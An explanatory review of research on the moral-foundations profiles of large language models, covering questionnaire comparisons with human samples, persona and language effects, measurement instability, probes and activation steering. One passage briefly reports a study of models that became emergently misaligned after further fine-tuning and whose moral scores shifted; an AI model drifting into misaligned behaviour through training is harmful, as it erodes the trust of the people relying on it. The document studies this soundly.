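In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). The models came from six companies and included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenes, the behaviour violates a single foundation. In one Loyalty scene, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from an earlier study.

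On average, the models rated violations of Care, Fairness and Liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of Loyalty, Authority and Purity as less serious. The gap was widest for Loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that training models to be honest may explain the Loyalty gap, since honesty often conflicts with loyalty. For example, the employee in the scene may be telling the truth.

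Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the American average, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues had found the reverse for GPT-3. Both results could be right, because greater size may first help a model give coherent answers, which brings it closer to people, while later improvements in training push its answers in a particular direction.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found a similar emphasis in newer models. They gave the MFQ and six other questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in English and Chinese. The models generally scored higher on Care and Fairness than on the binding foundations, though DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on Authority and Purity. Two Claude models had nearly identical profiles across all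 the questionnaires, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite, differed clearly. Knowing which company made a model is therefore not enough to predict its profile.

Some of these profiles are based on incomplete answers. The models gave no usable answer to 27 percent of the Loyalty items and 22 percent of the Purity items, even after repeated attempts. If a model skips items it would have rated low, its average for that foundation will be too high.

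Andersen and Dichas tested six smaller models that anyone can download. On a scale from 6 to 36, Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on Care and 33.3 on Fairness, compared with Norwegian averages of 26.7 and 27.0, but its scores on the binding foundations were close to the Norwegian averages. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also scored above the Norwegian average on Purity, at 26.7 compared with 20.0. The d² from the Norwegian average was 3.65 for Gemma 4 and 6.26 for Qwen3-14B.

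These distances are smaller than they may appear, because with five foundations the average d² of individual Norwegians from their national average has to be about 5. By this measure, Gemma 4 was closer to the Norwegian average than many Norwegians are.

Three of the six models failed an attention check based on the MFQ's two unscored items. These models tended to give similar answers regardless of an item's content, yet some of their averages still looked close to human ones. A small distance from human averages is therefore meaningful only if the model responds to the content of the items.

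### Playing a liberal or a conservative

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, gave moral statements from the 2009 questionnaire studies to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna. They combined the four models' answers and compared them with the answers of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from the original studies.

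The models answered first without an assigned perspective, then from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative, and finally as invented people with detailed backgrounds. One conservative persona is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa. The table shows the absolute difference between the models' average answers and those of the human group, in points on a six-point scale.

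| Foundation | Default, from liberals | Default, from conservatives | Playing a liberal, from liberals | Playing a conservative, from conservatives | Conservative personas, from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
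| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 1.38 |

By default, the models agreed with the statements more than either group did on every foundation. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the default answers match neither side. However, the models scored higher than conservatives by a fairly similar amount on each foundation, averaging 0.7 points. If we subtract that average from each of the models' scores, their priorities look much like those of conservatives, which seems to contradict Kirgis.

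A tendency to agree could explain this. Conservatives endorse the five foundations more evenly than liberals do, so a model that agrees with nearly everything will have a flat profile that resembles theirs. The same tendency might explain what Pellert and colleagues found, but it can't explain Kirgis's result, because those models rated some foundations higher than people did and others lower. Kirgis's scenes are therefore better evidence of the models' priorities, though the two studies also tested different models.

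The models imitated liberals much better than conservatives. Their answers as liberals were within 0.3 points of real liberals' answers on every foundation, while their answers as conservatives barely differed from their default answers. Adding a detailed persona made the conservative answers on Authority and Purity much more extreme, with gaps of about 1.4 points.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues see some stereotyping in these answers. They may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair because the personas combine several traits typical of conservatives, whereas the human average includes conservatives of every kind. A real Protestant shopkeeper in rural Iowa might also score higher on Purity than the average conservative. To test for stereotyping, researchers would need to compare the personas' answers with those of real people who have the same traits.

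### Language and nationality

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, tested whether language models adapt to their users' culture by changing their answers with the language of the prompt, in the same direction as its speakers' values. The study gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in eight languages. The answers changed, but not in the expected direction. According to a later study's summary, the models rated Care, Loyalty and Purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Eastern ones such as Chinese and Japanese, although surveys find higher Purity scores in societies culturally distant from the United States. By contrast, Shao and colleagues found that newer models' Loyalty and Purity scores tended to be higher in Chinese than in English.

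The largest comparison of Chinese and American models, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers ten models from each country, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model answered the MFQ-2 in Chinese and English, either with no stated nationality or as someone from China or the United States, 20 times per condition. The researchers removed everyone's general tendency to give high or low ratings, then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings of the 36 items and those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

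All 20 models resembled the American participants more than the Chinese participants. Similarity to individual people was low, averaging about 0.2, but it was 0.175 higher for Americans than for Chinese participants. Prompting a model in the participant's own language raised similarity by only 0.017, giving it the participant's nationality raised it by 0.014, and choosing a model from the participant's country raised it by 0.004.

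Even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This can happen if the Americans agreed more with one another, because a person with unusual or careless answers won't be similar to any average. In that case, almost any sensible set of answers would be somewhat more similar to the Americans' answers. But the difference in similarity was substantially greater for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average, so greater agreement among the Americans cannot fully explain the models' results.

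Care accounted for about a third of the gap. The models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to the Care items, while the Chinese participants gave them average ratings. The models were also closer to Americans on 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether certain actions can be justified. For example, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

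*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no sign that models are better at imitating people from their country of origin. It compared real survey answers with the answers that models gave when playing people from various countries. Qwen3-4B, from Alibaba, did worst at imitating Chinese people and best at imitating Slovaks, while Google's Gemma and the Polish model Bielik did best at imitating Chinese people.

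Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality has had mixed results. Giving Gemma 4 a description of a typical Norwegian survey respondent reduced its d², a squared distance, from 3.65 to 2.05, so the distance itself fell by a quarter. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on judgements about personal choices and social norms. Indian and American personas brought the models' answers slightly closer to people's on average, a Brazilian persona made little difference, and British and South African personas tended to make the match worse.

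Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, 50 times for each country. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the countries differed much less than in reality, particularly on Loyalty and Authority. Mistral 7B's answers showed statistically significant differences between countries on only two of the 36 items. Qwen 2.5 7B's showed them on 34, although a significant difference can still be tiny or in the wrong direction.

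Larger models did not consistently come closer to human answers. The larger Mistral model was closer than the smaller one, but for Qwen the smaller model was closer. The published distances are hard to interpret because one of them, for Japan, is 4.335, while two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4.

### Estimating what people in a country value

A model that answers inaccurately when asked to respond as an Egyptian might still estimate accurately how Egyptians tend to answer. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) asked GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2, and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people.

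The models tended to overestimate Care and underestimate Purity. They also overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models in the study included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the team ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro. Errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To check whether using English caused the errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. A questionnaire based on Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, with data from 63 countries, gave a similar pattern.

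The models may have been wrong only about how people fill in questionnaires, not about their values. People in some countries may choose high ratings more readily. A model could correctly rank Purity above Equality for Nigerians, for example, and still estimate both too low. Researchers could check for this by subtracting each country's overall average before comparing its priorities with the estimates. Purity, which the models underestimated most, is also the scale that failed Atari and colleagues' test for comparing national averages. The true national averages are also uncertain because the participants answered online and may be more educated than their compatriots.

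People are also poor at such estimates. When Graham and colleagues asked Americans to answer as a typical conservative would, the participants rated the relevance of Care at 2.46 out of 5 on average, while actual conservatives in the sample averaged 3.43. To find out whether the models are worse than people, researchers would have to compare their estimates for the same countries.

Predictions can correlate highly with people's real answers and still contain large errors. If people rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 and a model predicts 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is perfect although two of the predictions are a full point off. In Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o predicted how 940 people had rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings but missed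 them by a clear margin in 52 of the 60 situations.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results may not hold for the models of late 2026. There is some reason to expect newer models to do better. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the judgements of many older or smaller models had no correlation, or a negative one, with moral attitudes in national surveys, while those of more advanced models correlated substantially better. But even the more advanced models matched Western countries more closely than others.

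### Where a profile comes from

A model's answers could reflect the text it learned from, the human feedback that companies use to refine it, or deliberate decisions by its developer. These influences are hard to separate because companies reveal little about how they train their models, and the models differ in all three at once.

Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English, so models from any country probably learn a great deal from English speakers. Some may also learn from other models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, and this could have passed on the GPT models' values along with their abilities. Either explanation could account for the finding that Chinese models resemble Americans, but the finding does not show which is correct.

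Companies also train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, usually aiming for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Since avoiding harm is central to Care, this training could directly raise Care scores. The result presumably also depends on who gives the feedback, just as a classifier's results depend on who labels the texts. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers behind the 48-country study, told Dolan that the models' errors probably reflect both cultural biases in the data and how companies adapt the models for use as chatbots.

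Developers can also decide how a model should answer questions on particular subjects, and governments can press them to do so. China requires its companies' models to embody socialist values, yet these models' answers on the MFQ-2 were closer to those of Americans. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports on a study that found models' answers reflected the views of the companies and countries that built them. Both findings may hold, because a developer could control a model's answers about a politician or a border dispute without changing how it rates a statement about compassion.

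In Kirgis's data, models from the same company tended to have similar profiles. Feedback or policy could explain this, but so could overlap in the models' training text, and Kirgis does not claim to have identified the cause.

Researchers can learn more by changing one thing and testing the same model before and after. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) includes such a comparison for three models that became misaligned after further training on trivia data. Their average MFQ-2 scores on Care, Proportionality, Loyalty and Authority shifted noticeably, while those on Equality and Purity moved much less. Later training can therefore change a model's moral profile even when the training data have little to do with morality. But this training was unusual and designed to study bad behaviour, so the result doesn't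 show that ordinary human feedback produced the profiles of commercial models.

A more direct test would be to give the questionnaire to one model at each stage of its development. Another would be to train otherwise identical models on text from different cultures and then give them the same feedback. The earliest stages would be hard to measure, because a model that has learned only to continue text often doesn't answer questions properly.

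### Averages and disagreements

A model can match a population's average and still represent hardly anyone in it. If half of a country's people rate a statement about chastity 1 and the other half rate it 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average but gives a rating that nobody in the country chose.

Researchers can detect this by comparing all the answers instead of their averages. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses a version of the Wasserstein distance. In its basic form, this distance is the average number of points that the answers in one set would have to move to match the other set. In the example, every answer would have to move two points, so the distance is 2, even though the averages are the same.

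When a model is asked the same question 50 times, its answers may vary only by chance, whereas people's answers vary with their religion, age and experience, so the 50 answers aren't equivalent to those of 50 citizens. A model that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5 might still answer 5 when playing an atheist and 1 when playing a nun. People's answers to different items are also correlated. Norwegians who value Care highly usually value Fairness highly too, but Andersen and Dichas could not test whether this was true of the models, because they asked each item in a new conversation.

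Differences between countries can disappear in a similar way. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o mini questions from two large international surveys about which actions are justifiable, in the languages of the countries surveyed. Its answers varied considerably between languages, but the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller than in the surveys. On questions such as divorce, abortion and euthanasia, the answers for all countries clustered around those typical of Western populations. On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar acts, the model's answers were almost equally disapproving in every language, and more disapproving than people's. But its answers about political violence differed more between countries than people's did.

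## Whether a language model has stable moral values to measure

A questionnaire yields a moral profile for any language model that answers it, even one that picks numbers without regard to the items. Researchers need three further kinds of evidence to treat the profile as a fact about the model. The model should give similar answers when the wording changes but the moral question stays the same. Its ratings of general principles should be consistent with its judgements of particular cases. It should also have internal representations that correspond to the foundations and affect its answers. Passing only one of these tests is not enough, since a program that answered 4 to every item would pass the first.

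### Wording and answer order

In 2022, Gabriel Simmons raised an early doubt by describing "moral mimicry". As *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* summarises it, a model fits its moral justifications to the prompt writer's apparent identity instead of drawing on a stable framework. For example, if asked about a pupil who burned a flag, it might appeal to loyalty when the user sounds conservative and to free expression when the user sounds liberal. The models of 2022 are long out of date. Different justifications also need not mean different values, because a teacher may defend the same rule differently to a child and to the child's parents. A stricter test is to change only the form of the question and check whether the model's verdict changes.

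Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran such a test on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?". Suppose a model says yes to the first question 70 percent of the time and to the second 50 percent. These answers imply approval rates of 70 and 50 percent. Their average gives an approval rate of 60 percent, and half the difference between them gives a bias of 10 percentage points towards "yes".

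This calculation can't show where the bias comes from, since the model may favour the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. Huang varied the question, the order of the options and their labels separately. The largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer's wording and position. In several of the newest models, reversing the question made almost no difference, but this hid a bias of up to 0.42, on Huang's measure, attached to the verdict itself. Asking models to reason first changed the biases but didn't remove them.

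Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models convert these statements into verdicts. Two families of transcribing models agreed on 99.3 percent of the verdicts they both scored. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate measure that used graded answers instead of yes or no. The models therefore had fairly consistent positions on these dilemmas, which the answer format had partly obscured. This does not establish whether they are also consistent on the five foundations.

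Andersen and Dichas tested whether answer order affects a model's scores on the Norwegian MFQ. They ran it once with 1 as the lowest answer and 6 as the highest, and once with the numbers reversed, then converted the reversed scores back to the usual scale. A model that responds to the labels should get much the same profile both times, while one that favours the digit 5 would score 5 the first time and 2 the second.

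The order made a large difference even for the two models that passed the attention check both ways. Gemma 4's squared distance from the Norwegian average, d², was 5.42 with the usual order and 2.80 with the reversed one. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 8.98 and 4.42. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which order came closer to the models' real profiles, so they averaged the two sets of scores and reported the resulting d² values, 3.65 for Gemma 4 and 6.26 for Qwen3-14B.

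A third model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99 percent chance of passing the attention check with the usual order but only about 30 percent with the reversed order. Adding a short description of a typical Norwegian respondent to the prompt raised the second figure to about 98 percent. Andersen and Dichas call this an example of "cognitive phantoms", a term from Sanne Peereboom and colleagues, who warn that a questionnaire may seem to find traits that a model does not have. On this view, Qwen3-8B had no stable profile until the prompt described a person for it to imitate. A milder explanation is that the description helped it follow the instructions.

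Commercial models are also sensitive to wording. When Shao and colleagues tried two prompts with nearly the same meaning, scores changed more on the MFQ than on any of their six other questionnaires. Scores for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version changed relatively little across the questionnaires. The team used one prompt in April 2026 and the other in June, so updates to the models may have caused some of the changes.

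### What repeated runs measure

Models usually answer consistently when the prompt stays the same. Shao and colleagues ran every questionnaire five times in each language. A classifier trained on the other runs could tell which of the nine models had produced a given set of answers 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The classifier used all seven questionnaires, so answers to the MFQ alone might be less distinctive.

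Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, asked six chatbots to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 90 short scenes. Each chatbot rated all the scenes five times, in a different order each time. The study measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly

ICC = variance between scenes / (variance between scenes + variance between runs)

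An ICC of 1 would mean that each scene got the same rating in every run. The overall ICC ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for Purity scenes, but only from 0.05 to 0.57 for Loyalty scenes.

The chatbots' Loyalty ratings may be less erratic than these figures suggest. The chatbots rated most disloyal acts as fairly minor, so the Loyalty scenes may have differed little from one another. If the variance between runs were 0.2 for both foundations, and the variance between scenes were 1.0 for Purity and 0.2 for Loyalty, the ICC would be 0.83 for Purity and 0.50 for Loyalty, even though the ratings were equally noisy. The prompt's instruction that answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning may also have made the ratings more stable overall.

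A model's variation between runs is more like the random error in one person's score than the differences between people, because every run has the same respondent. Even a model that was perfectly consistent between runs would therefore not be comparable to a population. Among the 1,282 Norwegians, Care scores had a standard deviation across people of 4.2 points on a scale from 6 to 36. Given the scale's alpha of 0.62, the typical random error in one person's score is 4.2 × √(1 − 0.62), or 2.6 points.

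Andersen and Dichas avoided repeated runs by reading the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, its expected answer is 4.3, which is the value that the average of many runs would approach.

Treating repeated runs of a model as if they were different people also makes results look too certain. If a model's Care score typically varies by 0.5 points between runs, the average of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.5/√50, or about 0.07. Rewording the prompt might move that average by one point, about 14 times the standard error. A realistic margin of error therefore has to be based on runs with several wordings.

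### General principles and particular cases

In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues asked whether language models are "moral hypocrites". They compared models' answers to the MFQ, which covers general principles, with the models' judgements of short scenes. Oliver and colleagues report that the two sets of scores did not correlate, and cite another 2024 study in which neither type of score predicted how models chose between moral statements.

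These findings count against using an MFQ score to predict what a model will say about a real case. They don't show hypocrisy in the ordinary sense of pretending to have better values than one has. Oliver and colleagues say that some divergence is expected, because the MFQ asks about abstract principles and the scenes describe concrete situations. A model could consistently rate loyalty as important and still think that an employee who jokes about his company's bad year has done little wrong. People's general values are also only weakly linked to their everyday behaviour. But if a model's answers about principles are completely unrelated to its verdicts, it's unclear what the answers measure.

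*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mainly analyzes the decisions of 13 open models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, the researchers also had native speakers' decisions and MFQ-2 scores, and they tested whether the speakers' scores predicted the models' choices. They gave the MFQ to models too, but report the results only for completeness because earlier work had found such answers unreliable.

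The moral foundations rarely predicted the models' choices, and the results were inconsistent across languages. Care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages. Fairness predicted them in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions, and Authority and Purity predicted them only in Russian. Four of the 30 combinations of language and foundation were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance.

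However, this analysis used people's scores, not the models'. The result suggests that the models' choices don't follow the values of each language's speakers, but the models could still have stable priorities of their own. Some of the differences between languages may also reflect ability rather than values, because a model that understands a language poorly will make odd moral decisions in it. On the same dilemmas, the models matched native speakers' majority decisions with an F1 of 0.75 in English but only 0.32 in Hindi.

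### Linear probes

Researchers can also look for moral foundations inside a model. Each layer of the model represents a text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there were only two numbers, and that a moral sentence gave (3, 1) and a neutral one (1, 2). A probe with weights of 1 and −1 would score the sentences 2 and −1, so a positive score would identify the moral one. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and moral sentences lie further along it.

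In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six foundations, the original five and Liberty. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model without chat training. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic. The probes separated moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly, though each was tested on only 16 sentences.

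Reblitz-Richardson compared the six directions using cosine similarity to see how the foundations relate to one another. The table shows the results for one middle layer.

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
| Purity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

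The average is 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. If the model represented only whether a text was moral, the average would be close to 1. If the foundations had nothing in common, the average would be close to 0, as it was for six non-moral concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment (0.013). The foundations therefore seem distinct but share something. The shared part could be emotion instead of morality, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test for this.

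The foundations showed no sign of forming the individualising and binding groups. With Liberty counted as individualising, the similarities in the table average about 0.26 both within the groups and between them. But the test was too weak to rule the grouping out. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the expected grouping had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across the layers.

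*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* didn't find the grouping either. Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care in 12 of its 14 models, and Purity stood apart from the other foundations in 12. But Reblitz-Richardson found that Purity most often paired with Care. The arrangement evidently depends on the models, the texts and the method.

A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a moral foundation, but not that the model uses that information, let alone that it endorses the foundation.

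### Directions and features in larger models

*Tracing Moral Foundations* studies Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenes that violate it and a similar number that break only a social convention. They found the foundation's direction by subtracting the average activations for the second set from the average for the first, instead of training a probe.

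They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along that foundation's direction than non-moral posts. This was true for every foundation in all seven models tested before chat training. The directions must therefore come from learning to predict text, though later training strengthened some and weakened others.

The match with human perceptions is better than chance, but modest. Across these seven models, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for Loyalty to 0.61 for Authority, even though the researchers used the layer that separated the posts most clearly. Mformer, which was trained to detect moral foundations, reached 0.83 to 0.85 on its own test texts.

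The researchers take the separate directions as support for moral pluralism over the view that all morality concerns harm. This conclusion seems too strong, because they sorted the scenes by foundation before computing the directions and would probably have found separate ones whichever view is correct. In their appendix, they say more cautiously that the arrangement of the directions is not a direct test of the theory as an account of human morality.

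A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed picture. It is a second program that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few "features" from a very large stock:

activations ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + … + a constant

For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the sparse autoencoder rebuilds 4,096 numbers using about 64 active features out of some 131,000. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to respond to something fairly specific. The researchers selected the ten features closest to each foundation's direction in each layer they examined. GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated these features most, and people checked the descriptions.

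Some features fit their foundations well. One Care feature responds to graphic accounts of suffering, and others respond to public tragedies or the prevention of abuse. Other matches are doubtful. A feature matched to Authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one matched to Fairness responds to discussions of the quality of medical evidence. The researchers could not confidently link any feature to Loyalty, perhaps because they searched too few texts.

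### Steering

To find out whether a direction affects what a model says, researchers can add it to the activations while the model is answering. This is called steering:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A positive strength should raise the foundation's score and a negative one should lower it. In *Tracing Moral Foundations*, MFQ-2 scores changed this way, roughly linearly, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the Care score changed nearly six times as much as the Authority score at the same strength. Using the ten features instead of the original direction had a stronger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons, but it lowered the Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the original direction.

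These results are good evidence that changing a model's activations can change its questionnaire answers, but weaker evidence that the directions represent moral values. For each foundation, the researchers searched all the layers and kept the one with the strongest suitable response. A small shift in almost any direction could change a score fairly smoothly, and in at least one layer the change would probably go the right way. A stricter test would run the same search over layers for random directions and compare the results.

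The researchers also pushed the models towards Care and away from Authority, then gave them a different questionnaire about values such as tradition and benevolence. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 comparisons, but only 4 of the 14 models described their politics as more liberal.

Andersen and Dichas tried to change the models' scores on one foundation without changing their scores on the others. They subtracted the average activations for a sentence expressing betrayal from those for a sentence expressing loyalty. They then multiplied the difference by 5 and added it to the models' activations while the models answered the MFQ. They did the same with a pair of sentences for the individualising foundations and a pair for the binding ones. The table shows Gemma 4's scores with the usual answer order.

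| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Towards individualising | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Towards binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
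| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the Loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it raised Purity slightly more and Authority by over 8. These three foundations are also correlated in people, so they might be expected to move together to some extent. The other changes are harder to explain. The same steering lowered Care and Fairness by almost 8 points, although Norwegians who value Loyalty tend to score slightly higher on both. Steering towards betrayal also raised Loyalty, by 1 point. Steering in the individualising direction lowered Care and Fairness and raised the three binding foundations, the opposite of what it was meant to do.

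Steering towards betrayal also brought Gemma 4's profile closest to the Norwegian average (d² = 1.87), mainly by lowering its very high scores on Care and Fairness. A model's profile can therefore become more human-like without the model acquiring human values.

The Norwegian experiment doesn't show that selective steering is impossible. Each direction came from a single pair of sentences, so it may have captured differences in tone or topic as well as in values. Andersen and Dichas also used the same layer in every model and chose the steering strength by testing a model that failed the attention check. *Tracing Moral Foundations* used hundreds of scenes and picked a layer for each case, but its main results cover only the score that matches each direction, so they don't show whether the scores for other foundations changed.

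### Dispositions that depend on context

A sceptic could conclude that a language model has no moral values to measure, only answers to particular prompts. Reversing the answer scale can cut a model's distance from human averages by about 30 percent, and its MFQ scores don't predict its verdicts on concrete cases. The directions inside a model may also represent what a text is about rather than what the model favours.

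The reply is that a tendency can be real without appearing in every situation. A woman may be strict with her staff and lenient with her children, and someone who knows both facts can predict her behaviour well. Shao and colleagues take a similar view of language models. They conclude that the profiles they measured depended partly on the prompt but were not arbitrary products of it, and they do not claim that the models have human-like traits.

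This reply works better for some kinds of variation than for others. A model's advice about obeying an order may appropriately differ between a soldier and a civilian, and a good description of the model would include that difference. But if its advice depends on whether "yes" comes before "no", that is measurement error or a fault in the model. Researchers can average over details like answer order while keeping the situation fixed.

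How much averaging helps depends on how the scores vary. Suppose researchers compare several models on Loyalty in one kind of situation. The models' true averages across all reasonable wordings have a variance of 0.30, and a model's score on any single wording departs from its own average with a variance of 0.15. With n wordings, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between the models is

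0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15/n)

This is 0.67 with one wording and 0.91 with five. Repeating the same wording a thousand times would leave it at 0.67.

Even if a model's questionnaire scores are stable, they may not predict what it does in other tasks. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to test this. Until they have done so, a company that wants a chatbot to advise employees on reporting a colleague's misconduct would learn more from testing the chatbot on many versions of that request than from the model's Loyalty score.
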